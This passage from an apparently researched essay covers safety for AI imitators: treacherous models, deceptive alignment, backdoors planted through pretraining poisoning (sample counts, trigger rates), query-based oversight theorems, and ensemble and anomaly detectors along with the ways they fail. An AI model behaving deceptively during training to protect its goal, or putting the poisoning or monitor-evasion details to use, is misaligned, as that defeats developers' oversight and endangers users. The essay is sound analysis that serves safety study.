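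Cohen and Hutter's reply shows that the beings need an advantage over a direct description. Nobody has shown that they have one, but the reply doesn't prove that they lack one, because nobody can calculate the lengths of the programs. The argument is much weaker for a real imitator. A neural network does far too little computation for each prediction to simulate a universe until life evolves, so a treacherous network would have to acquire its goal in some other way.

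### The treachery ratio

Wherever the goal comes from, its effect on the length of the program still matters. Christiano raised this in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about an imitator that asks a human for help when its plausible models disagree. Christiano argued that such a method depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{treachery})}{P(\text{correct model})}$$

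which compares the total prior weight of all treacherous models with the weight of the correct one. If the ratio is far below 1, treacherous models have little influence even when the data cannot rule them out. If it is large, they can outvote the correct model at the critical moment. An imitator that asks for help can expose them, but the number of queries it needs may grow with the ratio.

Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. That would require a difference in length of only 100 bits. If the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in 10 billion, and it would be surprising if the shortest treacherous model and the shortest correct one were that close in length. So the ratio is probably extreme, but it could be extreme in either direction. If the correct model is 100 bits shorter, treachery is negligible.

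Cohen expects the correct model to be shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what a person would do and also determine when and how to depart from that prediction. The part that predicts the person is a correct model on its own, so the correct model should be shorter than the whole.

Christiano objected that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program could search for a good model of the clerk and then run whatever it found, which might be far longer than the search program. One could answer that the search program without the harmful goal would be an equally short faithful model. Christiano agreed that this would settle the matter but thinks it still needs proof. The goal may be what makes the program search well, and an equally skilled program without it may need extra bits.

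No one can calculate the ratio for the universal prior. For a neural network, the ratio depends on which models training tends to find, and theorists cannot yet describe those tendencies exactly. Christiano also suggested that training a network is more like picking the single most probable model than averaging over all of them. In that case, the network could be treacherous even if the odds only slightly favored treachery.

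### Planning without human limits

An imitator might also acquire a dangerous goal by copying people slightly wrong. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible model that imitates their decisions well has probably learned something like the planning behind them, but is unlikely to have learned it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the model might learn to plan without that limit.

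Cohen and Hutter argue that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", which has to include all the shortcuts and restrictions that people have. If some recorded actions fit the simpler idea, the imitator may adopt it and apply it in similar situations. They also argue that the best possible way to achieve a goal typically involves taking control of humanity, so that every available resource can go towards the goal.

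They reply that the records contradict a model that plans without limits. Nobody has ever planned that way, so the model would predict drastic actions where people took modest ones. It would start with more weight because it is simpler, but it would lose that advantage as records accumulated. Suppose it is 1,000 bits shorter than a model of human planning, but gives each recorded decision half the probability. After 1,000 decisions, the two models have equal weight. After 20 more, the model of human planning is about a million times more probable. A treacherous model doesn't lose weight this way, because it matches every record.

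A model could avoid the contradiction by planning like a human in most situations and without limits in a few special ones. But it would need to describe both kinds of planning and when to use each, which Cohen and Hutter consider an oddly cumbersome explanation of the data.

Ordinary records may not reveal some limits of human planning. If the clerk would give up on any problem after a day, but every recorded problem took less than an hour, an imitator that never gives up fits the records as well as one that stops after a day. The limits that prevent a catastrophe are much easier to detect, because someone willing to take over the world to get an invoice paid would write very different e-mails. The reply therefore succeeds against the extreme version of Krueger's argument, but it doesn't rule out an imitator that is somewhat too persistent.

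Krueger has countered that a network may discover planning first and learn the limits of human planning only later, with a dangerous period in between. This matters mainly if the network can affect the world before training corrects it. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, and noted that small errors in imitation may be harmless.

### Deceptive alignment

Someone with drastic plans could hide them by writing ordinary e-mails. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider a similar possibility in AI, which they call deceptive alignment. A model with a goal of its own behaves as its trainers want so that training will not change that goal.

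In their example, a robot's trainers want it to go to corner A of a grid, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change its goal after the first or second run but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal, and it never goes to B again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training does not change its goal, and it can go to B on the remaining three.

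Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for such behavior. The model's goal has to extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The model has to represent the fact that training selects for certain behavior, and have some representation of what that behavior is. It also has to predict that training will eventually stop or lose its power to change the model.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a goal could arise because training depends mainly on a model's outputs, and many goals lead to the same outputs. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model whose goal is to press the button then acts exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp. Once a model behaves well only to protect its goal, the goal has little effect on its outputs, so training does little to change it. But watching for a chance to defect takes computation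 that a faithful model could use for its task. They conclude only that deceptive alignment could happen.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples come from reinforcement learning, and they dispute two steps in applying the argument to imitators. First, they argue that training would favor an agent inside an imitator only if the agent helped to predict people. Such an agent could treat the world as ending when the prediction is finished. It would not need to know that it ran on a computer on Earth, or to care about anything after the next parameter update.

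This is their stronger reply. Hubinger and colleagues themselves think long-lasting goals are most plausible when training encourages them, for example through tasks where an action permanently affects later episodes, but a pure imitator's predictions during training do not affect which record comes next. The reply is weaker for assistants that also go through reinforcement learning. It also does not rule out a long-lasting goal arising by accident, since an imitator has to represent people who have such goals.

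The second disputed step is whether the agent could survive training. One part of the network would have to compute what a person would do, and the agent's only role would be to approve the result. Cohen and Hutter write that "a rock could do that", and they expect training to replace the agent with a constant "yes" or reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. They acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

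The answer also depends on how strongly training acts on parts of a network that don't affect its output. If the agent always approves, small changes to its parameters may leave the loss unchanged, in which case training doesn't directly push toward removing it. The agent might still disappear as training gradually changed its parameters for other reasons.

### Hidden triggers

Researchers have tested whether unused behavior survives training by planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), backdoors were more likely to survive further training in larger models, although they were not planted during pretraining.

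Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of mostly public text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

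In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text weakened this backdoor only slowly, which counts against the idea that training quickly removes anything that does not improve a model's predictions. But a backdoor can be a simple link between a trigger and a response, which may be easier to preserve than an agent with plans.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did so with three models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then used only clean data to train the models to operate a computer. The hidden behavior was a harmful action on the user's machine. The researchers counted how often a model took this action at least once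 in 32 attempts at the same prompt, for two kinds of trigger. These are the results for the more effective kind of poisoned text:

| Model size | First kind of trigger | Second kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models took the harmful action in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, their average scores on standard benchmarks were within one point of those of unpoisoned models. The backdoor was also hard to detect in the base models because they had not yet learned the conversation format the test used. It emerged when the first stage of clean training taught them that format.

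Larger models can retain less of a planted behavior than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes text that made models favor one option over another, without any hidden trigger. After later training on instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This result may differ from those for backdoors because a general preference affects ordinary answers, which later training can correct, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

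In all these pretraining experiments, the poisoned text showed or described the unwanted behavior, so a model that learned the behavior was predicting its training data well. The treacherous models in the three arguments would have no such examples to copy.

Models can also learn behavior that is absent from the training examples. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It then acted as if it were living in the 19th century in conversations that had nothing to do with birds, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave like the Terminator, a film robot that is evil in the first film and good in the sequels. They used only good behavior from the sequels, but the model turned evil when they told it the year was 1984, apparently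 drawing on what it already knew about the films.

The experimenters still chose the character and the examples to produce this result. Their experiments show that a model can pass ordinary tests and then behave badly when a particular trigger appears, but not whether training on human records would ever produce such a model if nobody planted the behavior.

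## Can an imitator know when to ask the human?

A treacherous model behaves like a faithful one until it makes its error, and at that moment the two predict different actions. An imitator therefore needs to run more than one model to get any warning. When its models disagree about the request to move the savings, it can hand the message to the clerk, a step researchers call a query.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator of this kind. It has no separate training period. It starts work with no records of the clerk, asks often at first, and learns from the answers.

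### Acting only as far as the models agree

The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Before each decision, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, counting only the actions that the human chose:

$$w(\pi\mid h)\;\propto\;w(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{human acted}}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$$

Here π is a model, *h* is everything that has happened so far, and *a*ₖ is the action at step *k*, after the history *h*ₖ.

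The imitator then ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a very small cutoff that the developer chooses. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any kept model gives it:

$$q(a)=\min_{\pi\ \text{kept}}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad Q=1-\sum_a q(a)$$

The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 unless the kept models agree exactly. The leftover, *Q*, is the probability that the imitator asks the human, who then chooses the action.

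Suppose two models of the clerk remain when the late-invoice message arrives, and the first one is correct.

| Reply | First model | Second model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask the manager | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Refuse | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The imitator answers by itself 75% of the time and asks the clerk the other 25%. It asks only because the two models disagree. If they had given the same probabilities, it would never have asked, even though the clerk's reply is hard to predict.

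Now suppose the message is a request to move the savings. The faithful model predicts that the clerk will phone the manager, and the treacherous model predicts a transfer to a stranger. For every action, the lowest probability given by either model is zero, so the imitator always asks the clerk. The clerk phones the manager, and the treacherous model loses all its weight because it gave that action zero probability.

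As long as the correct model is among those kept, *q*(*a*) cannot exceed the clerk's own probability *p*(*a*). Adding the cases in which the clerk answers, the total probability of an action is

$$q(a)+Q\,p(a)\;\le\;(1+Q)\,p(a)$$

In any one decision, the arrangement can therefore at most double the probability of an action, and it never takes an action that the clerk would never take. A low average loss does not guarantee either of these limits.

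### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. The demonstrator specifies whether a restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic look. Each client wants each feature a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. With three possible values for each of the twelve preferences, there are 531,441 models. The cutoff was 10⁻¹⁴.

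A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. Someone who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommendation lacks one.

Each run had 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, and about three eighths of them included a request. Over 20 runs, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of requests, and no client quit. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models' probabilities for one possible recommendation ranged from 11% to 44%. The demonstrator's probability was 22%, and the imitator used 11%.

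The test was favorable because one of the models matched the demonstrator exactly. No client was lost in 20 runs, but by the 3/*n* rule this shows only that the chance of losing one is below about 15% per run.

### The theorems

Let *w* be the prior weight of the correct model and |*A*| the number of possible actions. The first theorem limits querying. If *Q*ₜ is the probability of a query at step *t*, then over an unlimited number of steps

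$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}Q_t^3\Big]\;\le\;s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum is finite, the probability of a query has to shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop querying altogether.

The second theorem is about the correct model staying in the kept set:

$$P(\text{the correct model is always kept})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The reason is that when the human's actions come from the correct model, the reciprocal of that model's weight does not rise on average. It starts at 1/*w*, and by a standard inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/*w*. Until it does, the weight is above α, which keeps the model in the set. In the travel agency, the chance of losing the correct model was at most about 5 in a billion.

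The third theorem says that unlikely events stay unlikely. Let B be any event within the first *t* steps, and let *p* be its probability if the human had acted throughout. The theorem assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the correct model stays in the kept set is then at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3}$$

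This limit goes to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. In the travel agency, *s* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all models start with equal weight. The limit then guarantees that an event has at most a 1% chance under the imitator only if its probability under the human is below about exp(−3 × 10²⁰). The limit on querying is just as loose in this example, since the sum could not have exceeded 32,768 in a run of that length.

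The doubling argument gives a far better limit for a single catastrophic action. If the clerk's probability of sending away the savings is at most one in a billion in every situation, the imitator's is at most two in a billion per decision, or 0.01% over 50,000 e-mails. The third theorem also covers disasters that build up over many ordinary-looking steps.

Another theorem limits the reverse KL divergence, which developers cannot train on directly. Over *t* steps, its total grows at most in proportion to *t*^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero.

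### What the guarantees require

All of this assumes realizability, meaning that some model on the list matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that in many practical settings none will, and they leave approximate matches to later work.

Choosing the cutoff, α, is a second difficulty. It should be a few orders of magnitude below *w*, but nobody knows *w*, and the researchers have no general way to estimate it. If α is too high, the imitator may drop the correct model and lose its guarantees, while if it is too low, more bad models stay in the set and cause more queries. Because α has to be smaller than *w*, the upper limit on the number of queries grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/*w*.

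One remedy is to have the human make the first few hundred or thousand decisions. If models with half the weight mispredict each decision, the correct model's weight roughly doubles each time. The remedy works poorly if the bad models mispredict one at a time.

The computation is also infeasible, because the imitator has to weigh an enormous number of programs at every step, even if the list contains only fast ones.

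### How many queries could it take?

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case with N equally weighted hypotheses about the human, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one unknown decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the correct one predicts something else. On the other decisions, the wrong hypotheses err one at a time, while all the rest predict correctly.

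On every decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with the others, and the imitator cannot tell whether that hypothesis is right this time, so it has to query the human on all N decisions. The correct hypothesis has a weight *w* of 1/N, so the number of queries is 1/*w*. If the correct model is 1,000 bits long and has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the imitator needs about 10³⁰¹ queries.

Cohen agreed about the worst case but called it preposterous in the real world. Most wrong models would mispredict ordinary data almost immediately, so at first the number of queries should grow only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. This phase might end when the only wrong models left are treacherous ones, which can predict the human well but err on purpose. After that, Cohen expected the number of queries to grow at most in proportion to the treachery ratio, which is the weight of the treacherous models divided by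 the weight of the correct one.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm with a query count of this form. It handles two actions, 0 and 1, and requires every hypothesis to predict one of them with certainty. The developer must know a lower limit *w* on the weight of the correct hypothesis and an upper limit *m* on the combined weight of the treacherous ones. Kosoy also assumes that a predictor would be safe without the treacherous hypotheses, and that a query never makes matters worse.

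The algorithm first discards every hypothesis that weighs less than *w*. At each step, it compares the total weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 with the total weight of those that predict 1. If one side leads by more than *m*, the algorithm takes that side's action, because removing the treacherous hypotheses could not change the winner. It also acts if all the survivors agree. Otherwise it asks the human and discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

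While the total surviving weight is much larger than *m*, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. Once the total is down to about *m*, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, and there are only about *m*/*w* left. The number of queries is therefore roughly

$$O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{m}+\frac{m}{w}\right)$$

If the treacherous hypotheses weigh at most a thousandth and the correct one at least a millionth, that is about 10 queries in the first phase and on the order of 1,000 in the second. In Christiano's example, which also fits the formula, almost all the weight is on bad hypotheses, so *m*/*w* is about N.

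Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for predictable humans. He expected something like (*m*/*w*)² for unpredictable ones, because a treacherous model could then go undetected by shifting probabilities only slightly. But if the treachery ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, both cases require too many queries to be practical.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would err. The models would use up the most queries if each erred at a different time, but Cohen argued that no single model would gain from helping the others by erring at a worse moment. If many err at the same important moment, one query exposes them all. Christiano replied that competent models would avoid moments when a query is likely. Cohen answered that erring itself triggers the query while the correct model remains in the kept set.

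Christiano also questioned whether waiting for a human is always safe, since many systems might stop to ask at the same time. Waiting can be unsafe even for a single system. A self-driving car at full speed, for example, may need to act before anyone can answer.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* does without prior weights and relies on similarity between situations. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding a catastrophe at that step. The system tries to make the product of these probabilities over *T* steps almost as high as the human, called the mentor, would make it. The paper assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

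$$\big|\mu(x,\text{mentor's action in }x)-\mu(x,\text{mentor's action in }x')\big|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|$$

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two situations and *L* is a constant.

This assumption is not enough on its own. The paper proves that if a system's share of queries falls to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a mentor who would always avoid one. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one region reveals nothing about the safe action in another. The system never queries the mentor in most regions, so it has to guess there, and the small risks add up.

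The paper's positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. The system keeps mistakes rare by giving each policy in the class a weight, lowering the weight of those that mispredict the mentor, and picking a policy at random, with higher-weighted policies more likely to be picked. To limit the harm from each mistake, it then checks whether the mentor has ever taken the proposed action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not.

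Let *n* be the number of values needed to describe a situation. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) lower than the mentor's, and it makes at most *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) queries. With a million steps and one value, these bounds are about 1 percentage point and 100,000 queries. With ten values, far fewer than an e-mail needs, they are about 52 percentage points and 720,000 queries.

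Both this method and Cohen and colleagues' imitator assume that the human's policy is one the learner already considers. Cohen and colleagues' imitator can learn from an unpredictable human and needs no measure of similarity. The similarity method needs no prior weights or guess at *w*, but it assumes that the human always acts the same way in the same situation. It would also fail with a poor measure of distance. For example, two payment requests that differ only in the account number look almost identical, but one may be a fraud.

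*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the similarity approach to systems that must also do useful work and whose actions can permanently change what happens next. The average reward lost per step, compared with the mentor, goes to zero, as does the rate of queries. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's from 2019, allowed only a finite number of situations, so a system could eventually ask about every one. The new guarantee still weakens quickly as the number of values grows.

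### Ensembles of networks

In practice, developers approximate the list of models with an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately on the same demonstrations. The system queries a person when the networks' outputs differ by more than a threshold. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a version of DAgger in which a robot requests help if its networks' outputs differ too much or if it estimates a low chance of completing the task.

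*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) presents a measure of disagreement for robots whose networks turn random noise into an action step by step. The measure estimates the KL divergence between two networks by comparing the directions in which they would move the same partly formed action. It detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. When Römer and colleagues used it to choose which demonstrations to request, average success on three real-world tasks rose from 39% to 47% for the same number of demonstrations.

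In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) examined what this disagreement detects, using two networks and ten simulated household tasks. Tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but counting the demonstrations for each task did at least as well, at 0.82. Within a task, disagreement was barely better than chance at distinguishing starting positions that led to failure from those that led to success (0.55, where guessing scores 0.5). This was partly because the same starting position often led to success in one attempt and failure in another, which no score could have predicted.

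A gate, the rule that decides when to hand control to the human, can also do so too often. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) compared ThriftyDAgger with a gate based on a separate model's estimate of progress, using a real robot arm. ThriftyDAgger frequently handed over control during attempts that were going well. After two rounds of corrections, its average success over four tasks had risen from 49% to 53%, while the progress-based gate had reached 64%. However, the progress-based gate would act too late to prevent a catastrophic action because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it reacts only after something has visibly gone wrong.

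The threshold is as hard to set as Cohen and colleagues' cutoff. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows that a fixed threshold on ensemble disagreement did not match the moments when people chose to step in, and could not adapt as the imitator improved. Timing also affects what the imitator learns from the person's help. In one simulated task in Zhao, Li and colleagues' *TimelyDAgger* (2026), the robot later succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% of the time if the expert had waited until step 80. When the expert took over early, much of the demonstration covered parts of the task that the robot could already do.

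Handing over control can do harm, contrary to Kosoy's assumption. *CubeDAgger* (2025) reports a test on a four-legged robot in which an ensemble-based gate switched control to the human so suddenly that the robot hit walls before the human could adjust. The researchers ran a single trial and cut it short because of the strain on the operator.

### When all the networks are wrong together

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires the kept set to include the correct model, however many bad ones it also includes. A handful of networks may not include a correct one. If they all make the same mistake, they agree and the system does not ask the human. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about networks that replace engineering simulations, likewise notes that if the members of an ensemble arrive at very similar solutions, their spread is narrow even when their shared prediction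 is wrong.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less often than the best single model (90.5%). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A system that asked a person whenever any of the 15 disagreed would therefore have acted on a wrong answer in at most 1.6% of cases, which is still far too many for catastrophic actions. It would also have asked a person even when only one model was wrong.

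Networks that learn from the same records can make the same error for several reasons. If the clerk's old mail contains only routine requests, they may all answer the request to move the savings without phoning the manager. Missing information has the same effect. Without the clerk's ledger, all the networks still learn to name a payment day, and none gives a reason to query. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would make this error too, because its best models would agree on how often the clerk names each day.

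In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and probably more similarly as they get larger. If training tends to find treacherous models, ten training runs could all produce treacherous models. Kosoy suggested making the networks differ by starting them from different random values or adding noise during training, but agreed that this has no formal guarantee.

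Disagreement is more useful against faults that vary between networks. An ensemble would probably have disagreed about most of Feather and colleagues' metamers, but Elsayed and colleagues' altered photographs often fooled other networks too. A fraudster with copies of all the company's networks could also search for one e-mail that fools them all.

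## Can a separate detector flag behavior no person would produce?

An ensemble gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake. The company could instead use a separate program, a detector, to check each reply before sending it. The detector would only need to recognize that something is wrong with a reply, without knowing what the clerk would write.

### Two different tasks

A detector can look for unfamiliar inputs or for outputs outside the human range. Either can occur without the other:

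| | Reply a clerk might send | Reply no clerk would send |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar message | Agrees to a late payment | Answers a question about a meeting with "I love you" |
| Unfamiliar message | Asks the manager about the first offer to pay in cryptocurrency | Answers the first request to move the savings by paying a stranger |

A detector that flags unfamiliar messages would hold back the sensible question about cryptocurrency and let "I love you" through. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes unfamiliarity from failure in robots. A robot can succeed in a situation unlike its training data, and it can fail in one that looks normal because its successive plans contradict each other.

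Most published detectors for robots look for failures of any kind, including ones that people also make, such as dropping a bowl. Detecting failures well therefore does not show that a detector can pick out the errors no person would make.

### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when a learner that has only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Let *h* be a detector, *R*<sub>in</sub> its error rate on familiar inputs, *R*<sub>out</sub> its error rate on unfamiliar ones, and α the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs in use. Detection is learnable only if

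$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where inf means the lowest value that any available detector can approach. The right side allows a different detector for each kind of input. One that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right side is zero. The left side is zero only if a single detector can do both jobs almost perfectly.

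Familiar mail alone can't determine which messages a detector should flag if the same message can come from either a familiar source or a new one. Suppose requests to change a customer's bank details make up 1% of familiar mail and half the mail from a new fraud scheme. Whether the detector should flag these requests depends on how common the scheme is, which can't be learned from the familiar mail.

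Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. A finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the learner cannot tell which kind of input belongs in them. When there is no overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible e-mails of limited length is finite, but far too large for this result to help in practice. A 2024 follow-up by Fang, Li and colleagues, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, finds similar limits for detectors that only rank inputs by how familiar they are.

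Detection is easier in some cases, such as when images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show how such a difference helps in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, the detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will flag fewer familiar ones as it gets more training examples. They prove that detection is also learnable without this gap if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly enough.

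The clerk's mail is unlikely to have such a gap, since a fraudulent payment request may differ from a genuine one only in the account number. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

### The model's own probability

A detector can use the probability that the imitator gave to its own reply. Even a sensible e-mail has a low total probability, because there are so many other ways to write it. For example, a 40-token reply in which each token had a probability of 50% has a total probability of about one in a trillion. Developers therefore use measures such as the average or lowest token probability instead.

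*SAFE* (2025) tested four scores of this kind on two robot imitators that choose their movements as tokens. On average, the scores ranked a failed attempt as more suspicious than a successful one 48% to 56% of the time on familiar tasks and 54% to 62% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

A low probability may just mean that the action is rare among people, and an action no person would take can still get a high probability. The imitator without the ledger assigns a very high probability to naming a payment day, and a treacherous model could assign an equally high one to sending the savings to a stranger.

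### Distance from the training data

Another approach compares the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, with those it computed on the training data. Seligmann and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)^2=\big(f(x)-\mu\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(f(x)-\mu\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of features for input *x*, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

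This measures unfamiliarity, so Seligmann and colleagues added a check on their robots' output. The robots plan several movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts repeatedly fail to match, the detector raises an alarm.

They tested both checks on six real-world tasks, with about 80 attempts per task for each robot policy. They scored each check from 0 to 1, based on the share of its alarms that were correct as it caught more of the failures. With the π0.5 policy, the plan check scored 0.95 on a block task and the feature distance scored 0.73, but on a drawer task the feature distance did better, scoring 0.69 against 0.62. Counting an alarm from either check scored 0.81 on the block task and 0.68 on the drawer task. Both checks might miss a robot arm that never moves, as in Cowling's tests, because the scene still resembles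 the start of the demonstrations and each plan matches the one before.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained failure detectors only on successful robot attempts. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots, with failures and successes weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%. But most of the detectors on the real robots flagged too many successful attempts, at times nearly all, when the researchers set the alarm threshold in familiar conditions and then used a crumpled towel or one of a new color. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

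Features can also match when the inputs look nothing alike. A distance measured at the matched stage of the network would be almost the same for one of Feather and colleagues' metamers as for the photograph it matches, even if people saw only noise in the metamer.

### Telling human from machine

A classifier trained to tell the clerk's replies from the imitator's addresses the human range more directly. If it trains on equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's estimate that the imitator wrote reply *a* is

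$$D(a)=\frac{q(a)}{p(a)+q(a)}$$

where *p* and *q* are again the clerk's and the imitator's probabilities. In the late-invoice example, this gives 46% for agreeing, 55% for asking the manager and 62% for refusing, but 100% for any reply that the clerk never sends. The ideal classifier would even give the company the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of ln(*D*/(1 − *D*)) over the imitator's replies.

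A real classifier has to learn from examples which behavior no person would produce. If the imitator sends away the savings once in 50,000 replies, a training set of 100,000 of its replies will contain about two such cases. The classifier can improve its score much more by learning to recognize harmless habits, such as how the imitator uses commas. In rare situations, it also has few or no human replies for comparison. Even common errors can be hard to tell from human ones, as they were for the classifiers that tried to distinguish people's wrong puzzle answers from machines'.

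*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) defined non-human errors in advance, which avoided the need for human answers. In photographs of pets, confusing two breeds of dog counted as human-like, while confusing a dog with a cat counted as non-human. In images of skin lesions and prostate tissue, confusing benign with malignant counted as non-human.

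The system starts with an image classifier that gives each label a probability. A second model uses these probabilities to predict whether the top label is wrong. If it predicts an error, a third model predicts the type of error. When the third model predicts a non-human error, the system switches to the most probable label in the other group, for example from a breed of cat to a breed of dog. Otherwise it keeps the original label.

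| Images | Non-human errors before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 1,843 | 1,702 | −7.7% |
| Skin lesions | 220 | 145 | −34.1% |
| Prostate tissue | 191 | 167 | −12.6% |

Overall accuracy also rose slightly in all three tests. The second stage was the weak part, as its reported scores imply that it flagged only about 28% of the errors on pets, 39% on skin lesions and 10% on prostate tissue. They also imply that between a third and a half of its flags were on correct labels. Flagging every image with a below-average top probability would have caught more errors, but a larger share of those flags would have been wrong.

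On skin lesions, the whole improvement came from the classifier labeling fewer benign lesions malignant, down from 153 to 75. The more dangerous error, labeling malignant lesions benign, rose from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, the dangerous errors fell from 136 to 115.

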